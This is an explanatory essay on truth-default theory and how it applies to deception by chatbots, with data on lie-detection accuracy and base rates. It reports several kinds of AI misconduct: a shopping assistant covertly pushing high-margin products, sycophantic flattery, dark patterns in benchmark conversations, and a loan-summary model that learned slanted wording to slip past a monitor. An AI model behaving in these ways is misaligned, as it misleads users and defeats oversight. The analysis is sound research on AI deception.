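# The human presumption of honesty and deception by conversational AI

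## What truth-default theory says, and what deception by an AI means

Truth-default theory holds that people usually take what they hear as honest and do not consider that it might be deceptive until something gives them a reason to. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, set out the theory in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) and at book length in *Duped* (2019). He based it on experiments in which people listened to other people. Many people now also ask questions of conversational agents, which are AI systems they talk to in ordinary language, such as chatbots, shopping assistants and companion apps.

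Suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources on an essay topic. The chatbot lists several articles with authors, journals and page numbers, and the student copies them into the bibliography. But the chatbot "hallucinated" some of them, meaning that it generated references to articles that do not exist. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026), an essay that applies truth-default theory to AI, opens with students who used such references. A library search would have exposed the problem in a minute, but on Levine's account the student may simply never have wondered whether the articles were real. The student need not have been lazy, or have decided after some thought to trust the chatbot.

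Whether the chatbot deceived the student is a separate and less obvious question. The student ended up with a false belief, but that alone doesn't show deception, because people can also get false beliefs from a misprinted timetable.

### From belief to suspicion and back

Levine argues that people lie for the same reasons they tell the truth, such as wanting a job or wanting to stay friends. They almost always tell the truth when it serves their goal, and deception becomes likely when the truth would hinder it. In three experiments that Levine ran with two colleagues, nearly everyone was honest when the truth suited them. Deception was frequent when it did not, though some people still told the truth.

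Listeners start in what Levine calls the truth-default state, in which the possibility of being deceived does not occur to them. The state is passive, in that listeners do not examine the message and decide that it is honest. Levine draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people first believe new information and only later, in a separate step, may disbelieve it. He also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people understand each other's words by presuming that the speaker is cooperating.

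To leave the default state, a listener needs a trigger, which is an event or piece of information that makes them consider that the speaker may be deceiving them. An apparent motive for deception or a third party's warning can be a trigger. Levine posits a threshold that a trigger, or several together, must pass before the listener becomes suspicious, so a weak trigger may have no effect. A suspicious listener, in his sense, has suspended judgement. They scrutinise the message, search their memory and perhaps look for outside evidence. To conclude that the speaker deceived them, they need evidence strong enough to pass a second threshold, which Levine presumes is harder to reach.

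Suspicion does not last indefinitely. The listener may find enough evidence to conclude that the speaker lied, or may find evidence that clears the speaker and actively judge the message honest. Often neither happens, and the listener returns to presuming honesty. This matters to anyone who hopes to protect people with a warning, because the doubt it raises will fade if they find no evidence either way. People also discover many lies long after the conversation, through a confession or a stray fact. The student with the invented references may first have doubts when a teacher asks for a copy of one of the articles.

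Levine doesn't specify how high either threshold is. This part of the theory is therefore hard to test on its own, because if a listener ignores a glaring trigger, one can always say the threshold was high at the time. It is easier to test whether people begin in the default state at all.

### The default state and truth bias

Long before truth-default theory, researchers knew that people who are asked to judge messages call them honest more often than not, whether or not they are. This tendency is known as truth bias, and researchers measure it as the share of messages that participants judge honest. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that this share has always exceeded one half in his own research. But a participant who knows that the study is about lying, and has to mark each message "truth" or "lie", has already left the default state. If Levine is right, researchers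 have therefore underestimated how readily people believe each other outside the laboratory.

His favourite illustration, in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021), is that psychologists often have an assistant pose as a fellow participant in an experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor, so their detection rate is close to zero, well below the roughly 54 per cent that people score when researchers ask them to sort truths from lies.

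David Clare and Levine tested the distinction in *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) by having some participants list their thoughts before anyone asked them about honesty. *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment* (2014), Clare's doctoral dissertation, gives the design and results of two such experiments. In one, 72 participants watched taped interviews in which people talked about themselves, and wrote down what they were thinking. Coders then looked for thoughts that mentioned honesty or deception. Participants who listed their thoughts before the subject was raised mentioned it for 4.23 per cent of the messages, compared with 23.93 per cent for those who had first been asked explicitly whether the speaker was honest. In the other experiment, 68 participants interviewed an assistant face to face and gave their answers aloud. The corresponding figures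 were under 1 per cent and 8.46 per cent.

The gap between the groups is good evidence that asking about honesty prompts people to think about it. The absolute numbers are less reliable. People who answered the honesty question first had certainly just thought about honesty, yet they mentioned it for fewer than one message in four, so listing thoughts evidently misses a good deal. If it missed equally much in both groups, the true unprompted rate for the taped interviews would be nearer 18 per cent than 4. Even that may be too high, because people who have just ticked a box about honesty have little reason to write the point down again. Either way, listeners heard most messages without wondering whether they were honest.

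For the dissertation itself, Clare showed 186 students a ten-minute job interview. He told some of them that the applicant might be deceptive and asked them to try to catch her lying. Students who did not get this instruction and who listed their thoughts before seeing any question about honesty had an average of 0.42 thoughts about it, while students across the whole sample listed about seven relevant thoughts each. The instruction had a moderate effect, roughly doubling the number of thoughts about honesty. Across all conditions, 59.1 per cent of the students mentioned the applicant's honesty at least once, about the same share as mentioned her low-cut blouse (59.7 per cent). So many people do think about honesty at some point in a conversation, even if they rarely think about it for any given message.

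Clare had expected personal stakes to act as a trigger. He told about half the students that the applicant wanted a seat on a student advisory board, and the rest that she wanted a job as a research assistant, which other students had rated in earlier surveys as much less important to them. The stakes made no reliable difference to how often honesty came to mind. The manipulation was mild (students in the high-stakes group rated the relevance at about 4 on a 7-point scale), and a job interview may suggest a motive to deceive whatever the post. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that people become watchful on their own when the answer matters to them.

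Recorded speech aimed at a general audience produces a similar pattern. Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore (2020), in *The Truth-Default and Video Clips*, showed each participant one of six clips, including lectures, political speeches and a piece of investigative journalism, and searched the thoughts they listed for words related to deception. They found little sign of disbelief except in response to an over-the-top satirical report, and even then not from every participant.

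People can also be in the default state without showing truth bias. In *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, a study of voters who had seen a campaign interview, most did not mention deception when they listed their thoughts, even when the candidate belonged to the other party and was deceptive. Yet voters reported distrust and suspicion when they filled in rating scales. Their low opinion of the candidate's honesty had apparently played little part in how they listened. Similarly, when people say in surveys that they distrust chatbots, their answers may differ from what they think as they read a chatbot's reply.

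The same caution applies in the opposite direction. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants which found that people judging online information reject true items more often than they accept false ones. That is a serious challenge to the idea that truth bias carries over to digital media. It is a weaker challenge to the default state, because participants in such studies know that their task is to rate claims as true or false. (Whether some other theory explains belief better than a default does is a larger dispute.)

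### Why Levine thinks the default is adaptive

Levine recounts in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary of the theory on his website, that he first saw truth bias as flawed or lazy thinking and blamed it for people's poor record at detecting lies. He planned to call his account "Truth Bias Theory" but changed the name, partly because "bias" sounds like a defect. He now thinks that presuming honesty helps people form correct beliefs.

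In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks the reader to imagine a world in which nobody could take honesty for granted. Everyone would get bogged down assessing every piece of information they received. To learn from others and coordinate with them, people have to accept most of what they hear without checking it. He adds that the presumption of honesty is usually right because most people are honest most of the time, so a listener who believes everything will only occasionally be mistaken. Levine argues that the listener's gains from cooperation vastly outweigh these occasional losses.

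One evolutionary objection to truth-default theory is that if humans evolved the ability to deceive, they must also have evolved the ability to detect deception. Levine answers that deterring lies takes less effort than detecting them. Parents everywhere teach children not to lie, and every major religion and most legal systems forbid deception. A community that punishes liars when it eventually finds them out does not need each member to spot lies as they happen.

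The arguments for trusting by default apply unevenly to conversational agents. The argument that checking everything takes too much effort applies in full, since a user who verified every sentence would have little use for a chatbot. Whether believing chatbots is usually correct depends on how often they mislead, which is an empirical question. The argument from deterrence is doubtful, because a chatbot has no standing in a community to lose. The company that deploys it does, but users cannot complain about deception they never discover. Levine writes that trust is beneficial where honesty predominates and being duped does little harm, and that suspicion helps where deception is "pervasive or pernicious". A defender of the theory can therefore hold that the default serves people well with one another but is a liability with some machines.

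### What counts as deception by a conversational agent

For human speakers, Levine defines deception as intentionally, knowingly or purposefully misleading another person. A lie is deception in which the speaker states outright something they consciously know to be false. He says honest communication may still be inaccurate or incomplete. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* makes the same point with the example of a politician who is not lying because they believe what they say, even though a fact-checker can show that the statement is false.

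A definition for AI systems can keep this structure without taking a view on whether they have an inner life. A conversational agent deceives when its messages lead someone to a false belief and it produces them because they have that effect. To establish that causal link in a person, one would look for a motive, but in an AI system one looks at its instructions, what its training rewarded, and how its answers change with the circumstances.

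Under this definition, the invented references are usually an honest error. The system produced them because they resembled the references in its training data, and the student's false belief played no part in causing them. An answer that was correct when developers collected the training data but is now out of date is also an honest error.

The case is different when the company deploying the system instructs it to mislead. A retailer might tell its shopping assistant to steer customers towards the products with the highest margin and to present the advice as neutral. The assistant's messages are then meant to make customers, who do not see these instructions, falsely believe that the advice is impartial. The retailer's motive is an ordinary human one and fits Levine's account of why people lie, because the truth ("we earn more on this one") gets in the way of the sale.

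Training can also produce misleading behaviour that no one asked for. Developers commonly adjust a model by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model will tend to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. For example, a chatbot may tell a user that a weak business plan is strong, even if no one at the company wanted it to. It does so because similar praise earned approval in the past, partly because people believed it.

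Error and learned deception can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that training rewarded confident answers over admissions of ignorance because raters did not check the answers. The system would then invent a reference partly because it looked convincing, which is more than a simple mistake. A useful test is whether the system would still have produced the message if people had not tended to believe it. Answering that requires evidence about how the system was made or how it behaves across many conversations, since one false answer is not enough to tell.

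Deception also doesn't require a false answer. Steven McCornack, a communication researcher and Levine's former teacher, developed information manipulation theory in 1992 from Grice's rules of conversation. Grice held that listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, clear and relevant, and to give as much information as the situation calls for. McCornack recognized that a speaker can mislead by covertly violating any of these expectations, because the listener still assumes the speaker is meeting them.

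A customer might ask a shopping assistant whether a laptop's battery will last a working day, when in normal use it lasts five hours. "Yes, twelve hours" would be a lie if a salesman said it. But the assistant could also reply that the battery ran for twelve hours in the manufacturer's test, and leave out that the screen was dimmed and the wireless connection off. It could say that the battery supports a full and flexible working style, which is too vague to be false. Or it could change the subject to how quickly the laptop charges. None of these last three replies contains a false statement, but any of them might persuade the customer to buy the laptop. Levine counts omission, evasion and equivocation as deception, alongside lying. The presumption of honesty therefore includes both the belief that the assistant's sentences are true and the belief that it has not left out what the customer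 most needed to know.

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest treating a chatbot as playing a character and continuing the conversation as that character would. On this view, when a chatbot says something false, the model may have made it up, the character may be saying it in good faith because the training data were wrong or old, or the model may be playing a character who deceives, such as a dishonest car dealer described in its instructions. Belief and intention are attributed to the character, which does not imply that the model has either.

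The differences can show in behaviour. When the same question is asked many times, a made-up answer tends to change, while an outdated one stays the same. A model playing the dealer may quote a fair price for the same car once the dealer's instructions are removed, which shows that the information was available to it all along. The framework helps less with sycophancy, where no one has written the part and the model plays the flattering character by default.

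All of these occur alongside a milder phenomenon that the media scholar Simone Natale, in *Deceitful Media* (2021), calls "banal deception": the everyday illusions that designers build into AI products, such as a voice assistant's human name, jokes and conversational manner. Users generally know they are talking to a machine, but they go along with the illusion because it makes the product easier or more pleasant to use. Much of it never produces a false belief. It becomes deception by the definition above when it does, for example when the makers of a companion app choose its words to make users believe that the program misses them, and a user comes to believe it. Banal deception may also matter indirectly, if a product's human manner encourages people to carry over habits from human conversation, including the presumption of honesty.

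### Whether a system without intentions can deceive

Some philosophers would reject the claim that an AI can deceive. On a traditional view, deceiving someone means intending them to believe something you think is false. That requires beliefs about the world and about the other person's mind, and a program that generates likely continuations of a text may have neither. A stopped clock gives people false beliefs about the time, but no one accuses it of deceit. Saying that "the chatbot deceived the customer" can also draw attention away from the company that wrote the chatbot's instructions.

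Those who define deception by function reply that intention is sufficient for deception but not necessary. Biologists call it deception when a harmless fly has the stripes of a wasp. The fly intends nothing, but it has the stripes because they misled birds that might have eaten its ancestors. Levine partly accepts this view for humans. Following the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, he counts a message as deceptive if it has a deceptive purpose or function, even one the speaker is unaware of. *AI deception* (2024), by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, extends the functional view to machines. It defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

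The functional definition correctly implies that the stopped clock does not deceive, since it did not stop because stopping fools people. The definition does not excuse the company either, because deception that comes from instructions traces back to whoever wrote them. It is also compatible with part of the objection. On Levine's terms, a lie requires conscious knowledge that the statement is false, so someone who doubts that chatbots have such knowledge can consistently say that they deceive without lying.

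Even with this reply, the classification remains difficult. Biologists can point to generations of birds and flies as evidence of what the stripes are for. Outsiders seldom see a commercial chatbot's instructions, let alone what its training rewarded, so they must often infer the function of a misleading answer from the pattern of errors. For example, they can look at whether the errors consistently favour the deployer, or whether they disappear when the user can check the answer.

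## How often people and chatbots deceive, and what that does to accuracy

How well it works to believe people by default depends on how accurately listeners judge honest and deceptive messages, and on the base rate, which is the share of messages in a given setting that are deceptive. Psychologists have measured listeners' accuracy hundreds of times. They know less about how often people deceive each other, and even less about how often chatbots mislead their users.

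### Accuracy in the laboratory

The usual figures for accuracy come from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 206 published and unpublished reports. In total, 24,483 people judged the honesty of strangers. In a typical study, about 40 participants each judged 16 speakers, who each talked for a little under a minute. The participants had no special training and no polygraph, and could judge only by what the speakers said and how they said it.

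Participants in 292 groups sorted the messages into lies and truths and were right 53.98 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best group scored 73 per cent and the worst 31, but half of the groups scored between 50 and 58.

Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some ability to detect lies. Truths seem more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, measured relative to how much judges differ from one another. This gap is larger than most effects that social psychologists study. The ability shows up clearly over thousands of judgements, but it is of little use to someone who has to decide about one message.

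Levine wondered for years why average accuracy is just above chance and so stable. He now thinks that a small proportion of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away. He thinks most others lie well, and that how honest they seem has little to do with how honest they are. For example, if speakers gave themselves away in 8 per cent of messages and participants guessed at the rest, getting half of those right, the participants would score 54 per cent.

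The overall average combines very different scores for truths and lies. In the 207 groups for which Bond and DePaulo could calculate the two scores separately, participants correctly classified 61.34 per cent of the honest messages but only 47.55 per cent of the lies. Levine calls this difference the veracity effect. He credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, then a master's student at the University of Hawaii, and documented it with her and Steven McCornack in 1999.

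The veracity effect follows from truth bias. Bond and DePaulo's participants called about 57 per cent of messages honest, so they were more likely to be right when a message was honest. Someone who called every message honest would get all the truths right and all the lies wrong, so a high score on truths does not show skill at recognising honesty.

Most of these participants watched and heard the speaker, whereas people mostly read what a chatbot writes. That difference may matter less than it seems. Bond and DePaulo found that participants did worst with silent video, and that their accuracy with written transcripts did not differ reliably from their accuracy with sound recordings or with video and sound together. But those transcripts recorded what people had said, so applying the figures of 61 and 47 per cent to chatbots is an assumption.

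### The Park-Levine formula

Of the 384 groups in the meta-analysis, 343 judged equal numbers of lies and truths, so the 54 per cent figure describes a setting in which half the messages are lies. Because this even split is so common, its implications are a main theme of *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), which reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of truth-default theory.

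Park and Levine published a formula in 2001 that gives the expected accuracy at any other base rate:

total accuracy = (share honest × accuracy on truths) + (share deceptive × accuracy on lies)

A listener who correctly judges 61 per cent of truths and 47 per cent of lies will be right 0.5 × 61 + 0.5 × 47 = 54 per cent of the time if half the messages are deceptive. If only one message in ten is deceptive, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 61 + 0.1 × 47 = 59.6 per cent. It rises even though the listener is no better at judging, because more of the messages are honest and a truth-biased listener tends to get those right.

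At the same base rate, a listener who believed everything would be right 90 per cent of the time. A listener who tries to spot lies scores 30 percentage points lower, because most of the messages they doubt are honest. Out of 1,000 messages, 100 are lies. This listener catches 47 of them but also disbelieves 351 of the 900 honest messages (39 per cent). Only 47 of the 398 "lie" verdicts are correct, or about 12 per cent. By contrast, in laboratory groups that judged equal numbers of lies and truths, Bond and DePaulo found that "lie" verdicts were right 55.84 per cent of the time.

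The formula is a weighted average, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments can test whether accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies stay the same when the base rate changes. If listeners sensed that lies had become common and grew warier, they would judge lies more accurately and truths less accurately, and a calculation based on the old figures would be wrong. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, that varied the proportion of lies. In all three, overall accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages (the average correlation was 0.61). This was true both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched.

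The result bears on a long dispute between Park and Levine's side and Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher who helped develop interpersonal deception theory. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Burgoon from Park and Levine's side, her theory holds that people are sensitive to whether a conversation partner is honest. The two sides disagree about how much live interaction weakens the effect of the base rate. The three experiments support Park and Levine on this point, but they were limited to laboratory encounters, and someone who dealt with the same source for months might still learn how often it misleads.

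### Discernment and response bias

Two listeners can have the same overall score for very different reasons, so researchers use two measures from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each message gives the listener an impression of dishonesty, which varies in strength. Lies give a slightly stronger impression than truths on average, but the two overlap. The listener sets a cut-off and says "lie" whenever the impression is stronger than that.

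Discernment, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impression from lies and the average impression from truths, in standard deviations. A listener with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two apart. Response bias, written c, is the position of the listener's cut-off for saying "lie" relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the listener is reluctant to say "lie", and a negative c means the reverse.

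Both measures come from the same two percentages. Let H be the share of lies that the listener calls lies, and F the share of truths that the listener wrongly calls lies. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

For the average laboratory participant, H is 47 per cent and F, the share of truths that the participant did not believe, is 39 per cent. The corresponding z values are about −0.08 and −0.28, which give a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about 0.18. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ for each group separately and found a slightly higher mean of 0.24. With discernment this weak, the cut-off hardly affects accuracy when half the messages are lies. A listener with no truth bias would still score only about 54 per cent.

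Suppose that a news story about scams makes this participant more suspicious in general. The participant lowers the cut-off and calls 60 per cent of lies "lies", up from 47, but also calls 52 per cent of truths "lies", up from 39. Discernment is still about 0.20, while c has fallen from 0.18 to about −0.15. When half the messages are lies, accuracy is still 54 per cent, because the gain on lies offsets the loss on truths. When one in ten is a lie, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 60 = 49.2 per cent.

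The table compares this listener with three others, each judging 1,000 messages, 100 of which are lies. The last row shows the results if some other intervention raised the share of lies caught to 60 per cent and left judgements of honest messages unchanged.

| Listener | Lies caught (of 100) | Honest messages doubted (of 900) | Accuracy | "Lie" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | none given |
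| Average laboratory participant | 47 | 351 | 59.6% | 12% |
| More suspicious in general | 60 | 468 | 49.2% | 11% |
| More discerning | 60 | 351 | 60.9% | 15% |

If a study reported only how many lies people caught, the last two listeners would appear equally improved. A label, warning or training course restores appropriate suspicion only if it raises doubt about misleading messages more than about honest ones. Researchers can check this only by including honest messages in the test.

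The first listener in the table has the best accuracy but believes every lie, so accuracy isn't all that matters. A generally suspicious listener catches 13 more lies but doubts 117 more honest messages, or nine for each extra lie caught. At this base rate, general suspicion is worthwhile if missing a lie does more than nine times as much harm as doubting an honest message. That could well be true when the message asks someone to transfer their savings, but is unlikely when it recommends a restaurant.

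Real listeners seem to behave much like the hypothetical one. In an early experiment, Levine and McCornack warned participants that the speaker might be deceptive, which reduced truth bias without eliminating it. Levine now interprets such research in terms of the veracity effect, in which suspicion lowers accuracy on truths and raises it on lies, and the gains and losses average out. Bond and DePaulo found the same trade-off between studies. In studies where participants caught more lies, they also tended to misjudge more truths (accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths correlated at −0.53). Bond and DePaulo concluded that studies differ mainly in how readily participants say "lie", and much less in how well they tell lies from truths.

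Differences between people fit the same account. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites a large replication effort in which people who were generally more trusting showed more truth bias but were neither better nor worse at detecting deception. Response bias can also shift towards belief without good reason. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which hearing someone question a speaker makes people find the speaker more believable, even when the answer is identical, but does not make their judgments more accurate.

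Other researchers doubt that suspicion leaves discernment unchanged. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) describes the evidence as mixed. Several studies it reviews found little or no effect of suspicion on accuracy. In another, suspicion improved the detection of lies, and moderate suspicion gave the best accuracy on truths. In the paper's own experiments, participants in a distrustful frame of mind judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars, so their discernment was below zero. Stel and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to mistaken beliefs about how liars behave.

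Levine finds the result hard to believe. Blinking and looking away are poor signs of lying, but they are not reliable signs of honesty either, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not below it. He suspects that the truth-tellers were unusually awkward and the liars unusually smooth, which can easily happen when a study uses few speakers. His objection is persuasive, given how rarely other studies have found anything similar. If Stel and colleagues are right, general suspicion harms accuracy more than the table implies.

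### How often people lie

One deceptive message in ten is probably too high an estimate for human conversation. In *Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 998 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The question appeared in an online survey, between questions about cat litter and water softeners. The survey defined lying broadly, as any intentional attempt to mislead, including truths with "a few essential details made up or left out".

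Respondents reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, but 59.9 per cent said they had told none. The most prolific 5.3 per cent told half of all the lies, and the top 1 per cent told more than a fifth, so the average overstates how often a typical respondent lied. In an older diary study that Serota and colleagues reanalysed, 76 of 77 students told at least one lie in a week. Most people lie occasionally, even if they tell no lies on a given day.

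The same lopsided pattern appears outside the United States. Levine's *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* lists a 2024 paper by Serota and others that reports the pattern in seven studies from five continents.

A count of lies per day does not give a base rate, because it leaves out how many honest messages the same people sent. A longer study by Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan comes closer. It followed 632 people for 91 days and found that lies made up about 7 per cent of their communication, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham release *New research shows most people are honest—except for a few* (2021). Participants reported 116,366 lies and described almost 90 per cent of them as little white lies. About three quarters of the participants lied infrequently throughout, while the top 1 per cent told more than 15 lies a day.

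If 7 per cent of messages are lies, the average laboratory participant would be right 60 per cent of the time, and only about 8 per cent of their "lie" verdicts would be correct. Someone who believed every message would be right 93 per cent of the time. Excluding white lies, less than 1 per cent of messages are lies. These rates of lying depend on people remembering their lies and reporting them honestly, which is least certain for the prolific liars who contribute most to the total. But even if people told three times as many lies as they admitted, about four messages in five would be honest.

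### How often chatbots mislead

The available figures for chatbots measure different things, and most come from situations that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. One of the best-known tests, DarkBench, checks for "dark patterns", a web design term for tricks that steer users against their own interests. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly half of the DarkBench conversations, across 14 models, contained such patterns.

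The five patterns are sycophancy; "brand bias", which means favouring particular products or services; "sneaking", which means adding or altering content beyond what the user wanted without making the change obvious; implying that the chatbot has human feelings or memories; and producing harmful content. A chatbot is sneaking, for example, if it quietly changes a letter's argument while rewriting it. Much of this is deception if the chatbot gives the answer because users will believe it. But a chatbot that gives accurate instructions for something dangerous has not misled anyone. DarkBench's figure of one half is therefore a rate of manipulative or harmful behaviour, and the rate of deception could be much lower. It could also be higher in some respects, because a misleading omission may not fit any of the five patterns.

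Another test, ImpactBench, measures what happens to the person rather than what the model writes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues say it uses simulated, adversarial, multi-turn conversations. A measure of outcomes could give much more weight to an honest mistake that the user acted on than to a deceptive reply that the user ignored. Its score therefore can't be converted into a share of deceptive messages.

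*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest definition of deception, counting every way of misleading covered by McCornack's information manipulation theory, including omission and vagueness. The paper presents a tool for analysing misleading answers, based on that theory. To test it, the researchers gave 600 scenarios from an existing benchmark to the model DeepSeek-R1. In each scenario, some pressure or reward favoured deception; in one kind, a financial adviser is under pressure to misrepresent a risk. The model had to write a "thought" and then a response. Two experts labelled the results by hand, with high agreement, and judged 39.5 per cent of the thoughts deceptive.

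That percentage is useful for testing a detector, which needs plenty of examples of both kinds, but it is weak evidence of how often chatbots deceive in everyday use. The benchmark's designers chose scenarios in which deception was likely, much as psychologists make half of their messages lies. Also, a chatbot's users would see the response but might never see the thought. Cai and colleagues used a second benchmark, OpenDeception, whose 50 scenarios include telephone fraud and emotional deception but, by design, no white lies. In Serota and colleagues' 91-day study, almost all the lies were white lies. Comparing the two rates would therefore mean comparing fraud by chatbots with polite lies by people.

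Researchers who agree on a definition may still disagree on how to label a given reply. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They point out that many tests put the model in a fictional scenario, which makes deception much easier to produce but may show only role play. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. If the model then contradicts an answer it gave elsewhere, an observer might label the new answer a lie even though it was honest in context.

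Another difficulty is that misleading behaviour may be a learned reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any thought about what its owner believes. They also describe a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The model might have been planning or acting out of habit, and Smith and colleagues want detectors tested only on cases of planning. The distinction matters less under a functional definition of deception, since the slanted summaries survived training because they misled the monitor.

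The measured rate of deception depends considerably on which behaviours are counted. Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy, reasoning that developers can measure it from behaviour and reduce it with ordinary training. DarkBench includes it, so a flattering reply would raise only the DarkBench rate. Observers also do not always agree, even when they know what to look for. Poonsiriwong and colleagues scripted dark patterns into conversations for an experiment, and human coders who checked the results showed substantial but imperfect agreement with the script.

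Suppose, despite those reservations, that half of a chatbot's replies were misleading, in line with the DarkBench figure, and that people judged them as accurately as they judge human speakers. The formula gives 54 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 50 per cent a user would get by believing everything. General suspicion would no longer reduce accuracy, and it would help users detect more of the misleading replies, so it would be a sensible precaution whenever being misled was worse than doubting an honest reply. Levine's case for trusting by default would no longer hold at that rate.

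But the share of replies that are misleading can be much lower than the share of conversations that contain one. If half of a chatbot's everyday conversations contained one misleading reply in ten, and the other half contained none, only 5 per cent of replies would be misleading. Accuracy would then be 60.3 per cent for a user who tried to spot them and 95 per cent for one who believed everything. Counting replies instead of conversations is therefore enough to change which user is more accurate. A usable base rate would need a random sample of ordinary conversations, with a label for each reply, and the developers hold those conversations.

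### Motives and hidden instructions

Any single rate of deception, for people or for machines, also averages over very different situations. Because lying depends on motive, the same person may be honest for a week and then lie several times on the day of a missed deadline. In the 91-day study, stable differences between people explained about 58 per cent of the variation in lying, and day-to-day changes within the same person explained the other 42 per cent. Human deception therefore clusters around certain speakers and occasions. But speakers have separate motives, so a customer who distrusts one salesman's advice can ask another, who may earn no commission on the product.

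A chatbot's misleading replies can be much more concentrated in one topic. Suppose a retailer's shopping assistant, with a hidden instruction to push high-margin products, answers 1,000 questions, 900 about deliveries and returns and 100 about which product to buy. If it misleads customers on all 100 product questions and no others, its overall base rate of deception is one in ten, as in the earlier example, and customers who believe everything are right 90 per cent of the time. But they are wrong about every recommendation, because the base rate on that topic is 100 per cent.

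Being more suspicious of everything the assistant says wouldn't help these customers much, because they would start to doubt correct information about deliveries. Knowing which topic to doubt would protect them completely, but they can't learn that from an average rate of deception across many topics. Testing the underlying model without the retailer's instruction would miss the problem. The retailer could also change the instruction overnight, so yesterday's rate may not apply today. Customers who tried to check by asking the assistant again, or by comparing its advice with what it told their friends, would find that the answers agreed.

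## Other explanations of why people believe what they are told

A customer who accepts a shopping assistant's slanted laptop recommendation may, as Levine holds, never have considered that the assistant might mislead. Or the customer may have been too busy to reject the claim, assumed that a shop's software usually gives honest advice, or known too little about laptops to notice anything wrong. Psychologists have built a theory of belief around each possibility. How best to protect the customer depends on which theory is right, because a warning about chatbots does little for someone too busy to act on it.

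### The Spinozan view: understanding is accepting

Descartes thought that people first understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it, whereas Spinoza thought that people accept an idea as soon as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested these views experimentally in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. They compared the mind as Spinoza saw it to a library that labels only its fiction, where a new novel looks like non-fiction until a librarian has read and labelled it. If people reject a claim by labelling it "false", then someone who is distracted at that moment should go on believing it. Distraction should not make anyone doubt a true claim, which needs no label.

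In the experiment, 35 students learned what they thought were Hopi words from sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. In a later test, students correctly identified 55 per cent of true sentences without the tone and 58 per cent with it. For false sentences, the figure fell from 55 to 35 per cent with the tone. Students also remembered more of the false sentences as true (33 per cent, up from 21), though this rise narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. A general habit of guessing "true" does not explain the result, because when students mistook new sentences for ones they had seen, they more often called them false than true.

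Gilbert and colleagues then tested whether people could prepare to disbelieve. Women watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after each face, whether the man's happiness was real or faked. Interruption again reduced accuracy only for the fakes, from 65 to 35 per cent, and learning the truth beforehand did not help. The researchers inferred that people cannot easily adopt a sceptical attitude in advance. The evidence for this is weak, because a study of 18 participants who each saw four interrupted faces could easily miss a real benefit of forewarning.

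Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, moved from invented words to judgements about people. Participants read two crime reports in which false statements, marked in red type, made one crime look worse and the other milder. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder. Among distracted readers, the recommended term was nearly twice as long in the first case as in the second.

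A close replication supports only half of this. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the crime reports into French and analysed data from 74 students who listened to them and 43 who read them. In both experiments, the false statements swayed the recommended punishments even though participants knew which statements were false, so labelling a claim as false may not stop it from influencing people. But the false statements swayed undistracted participants about as much as distracted ones. The role of distraction, which is the distinctive part of the Spinozan view, therefore did not replicate. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that statements people have met before feel familiar, and that people take the familiarity for a sign of truth. If so, the mistake may arise when people remember a claim, not when they first understand it.

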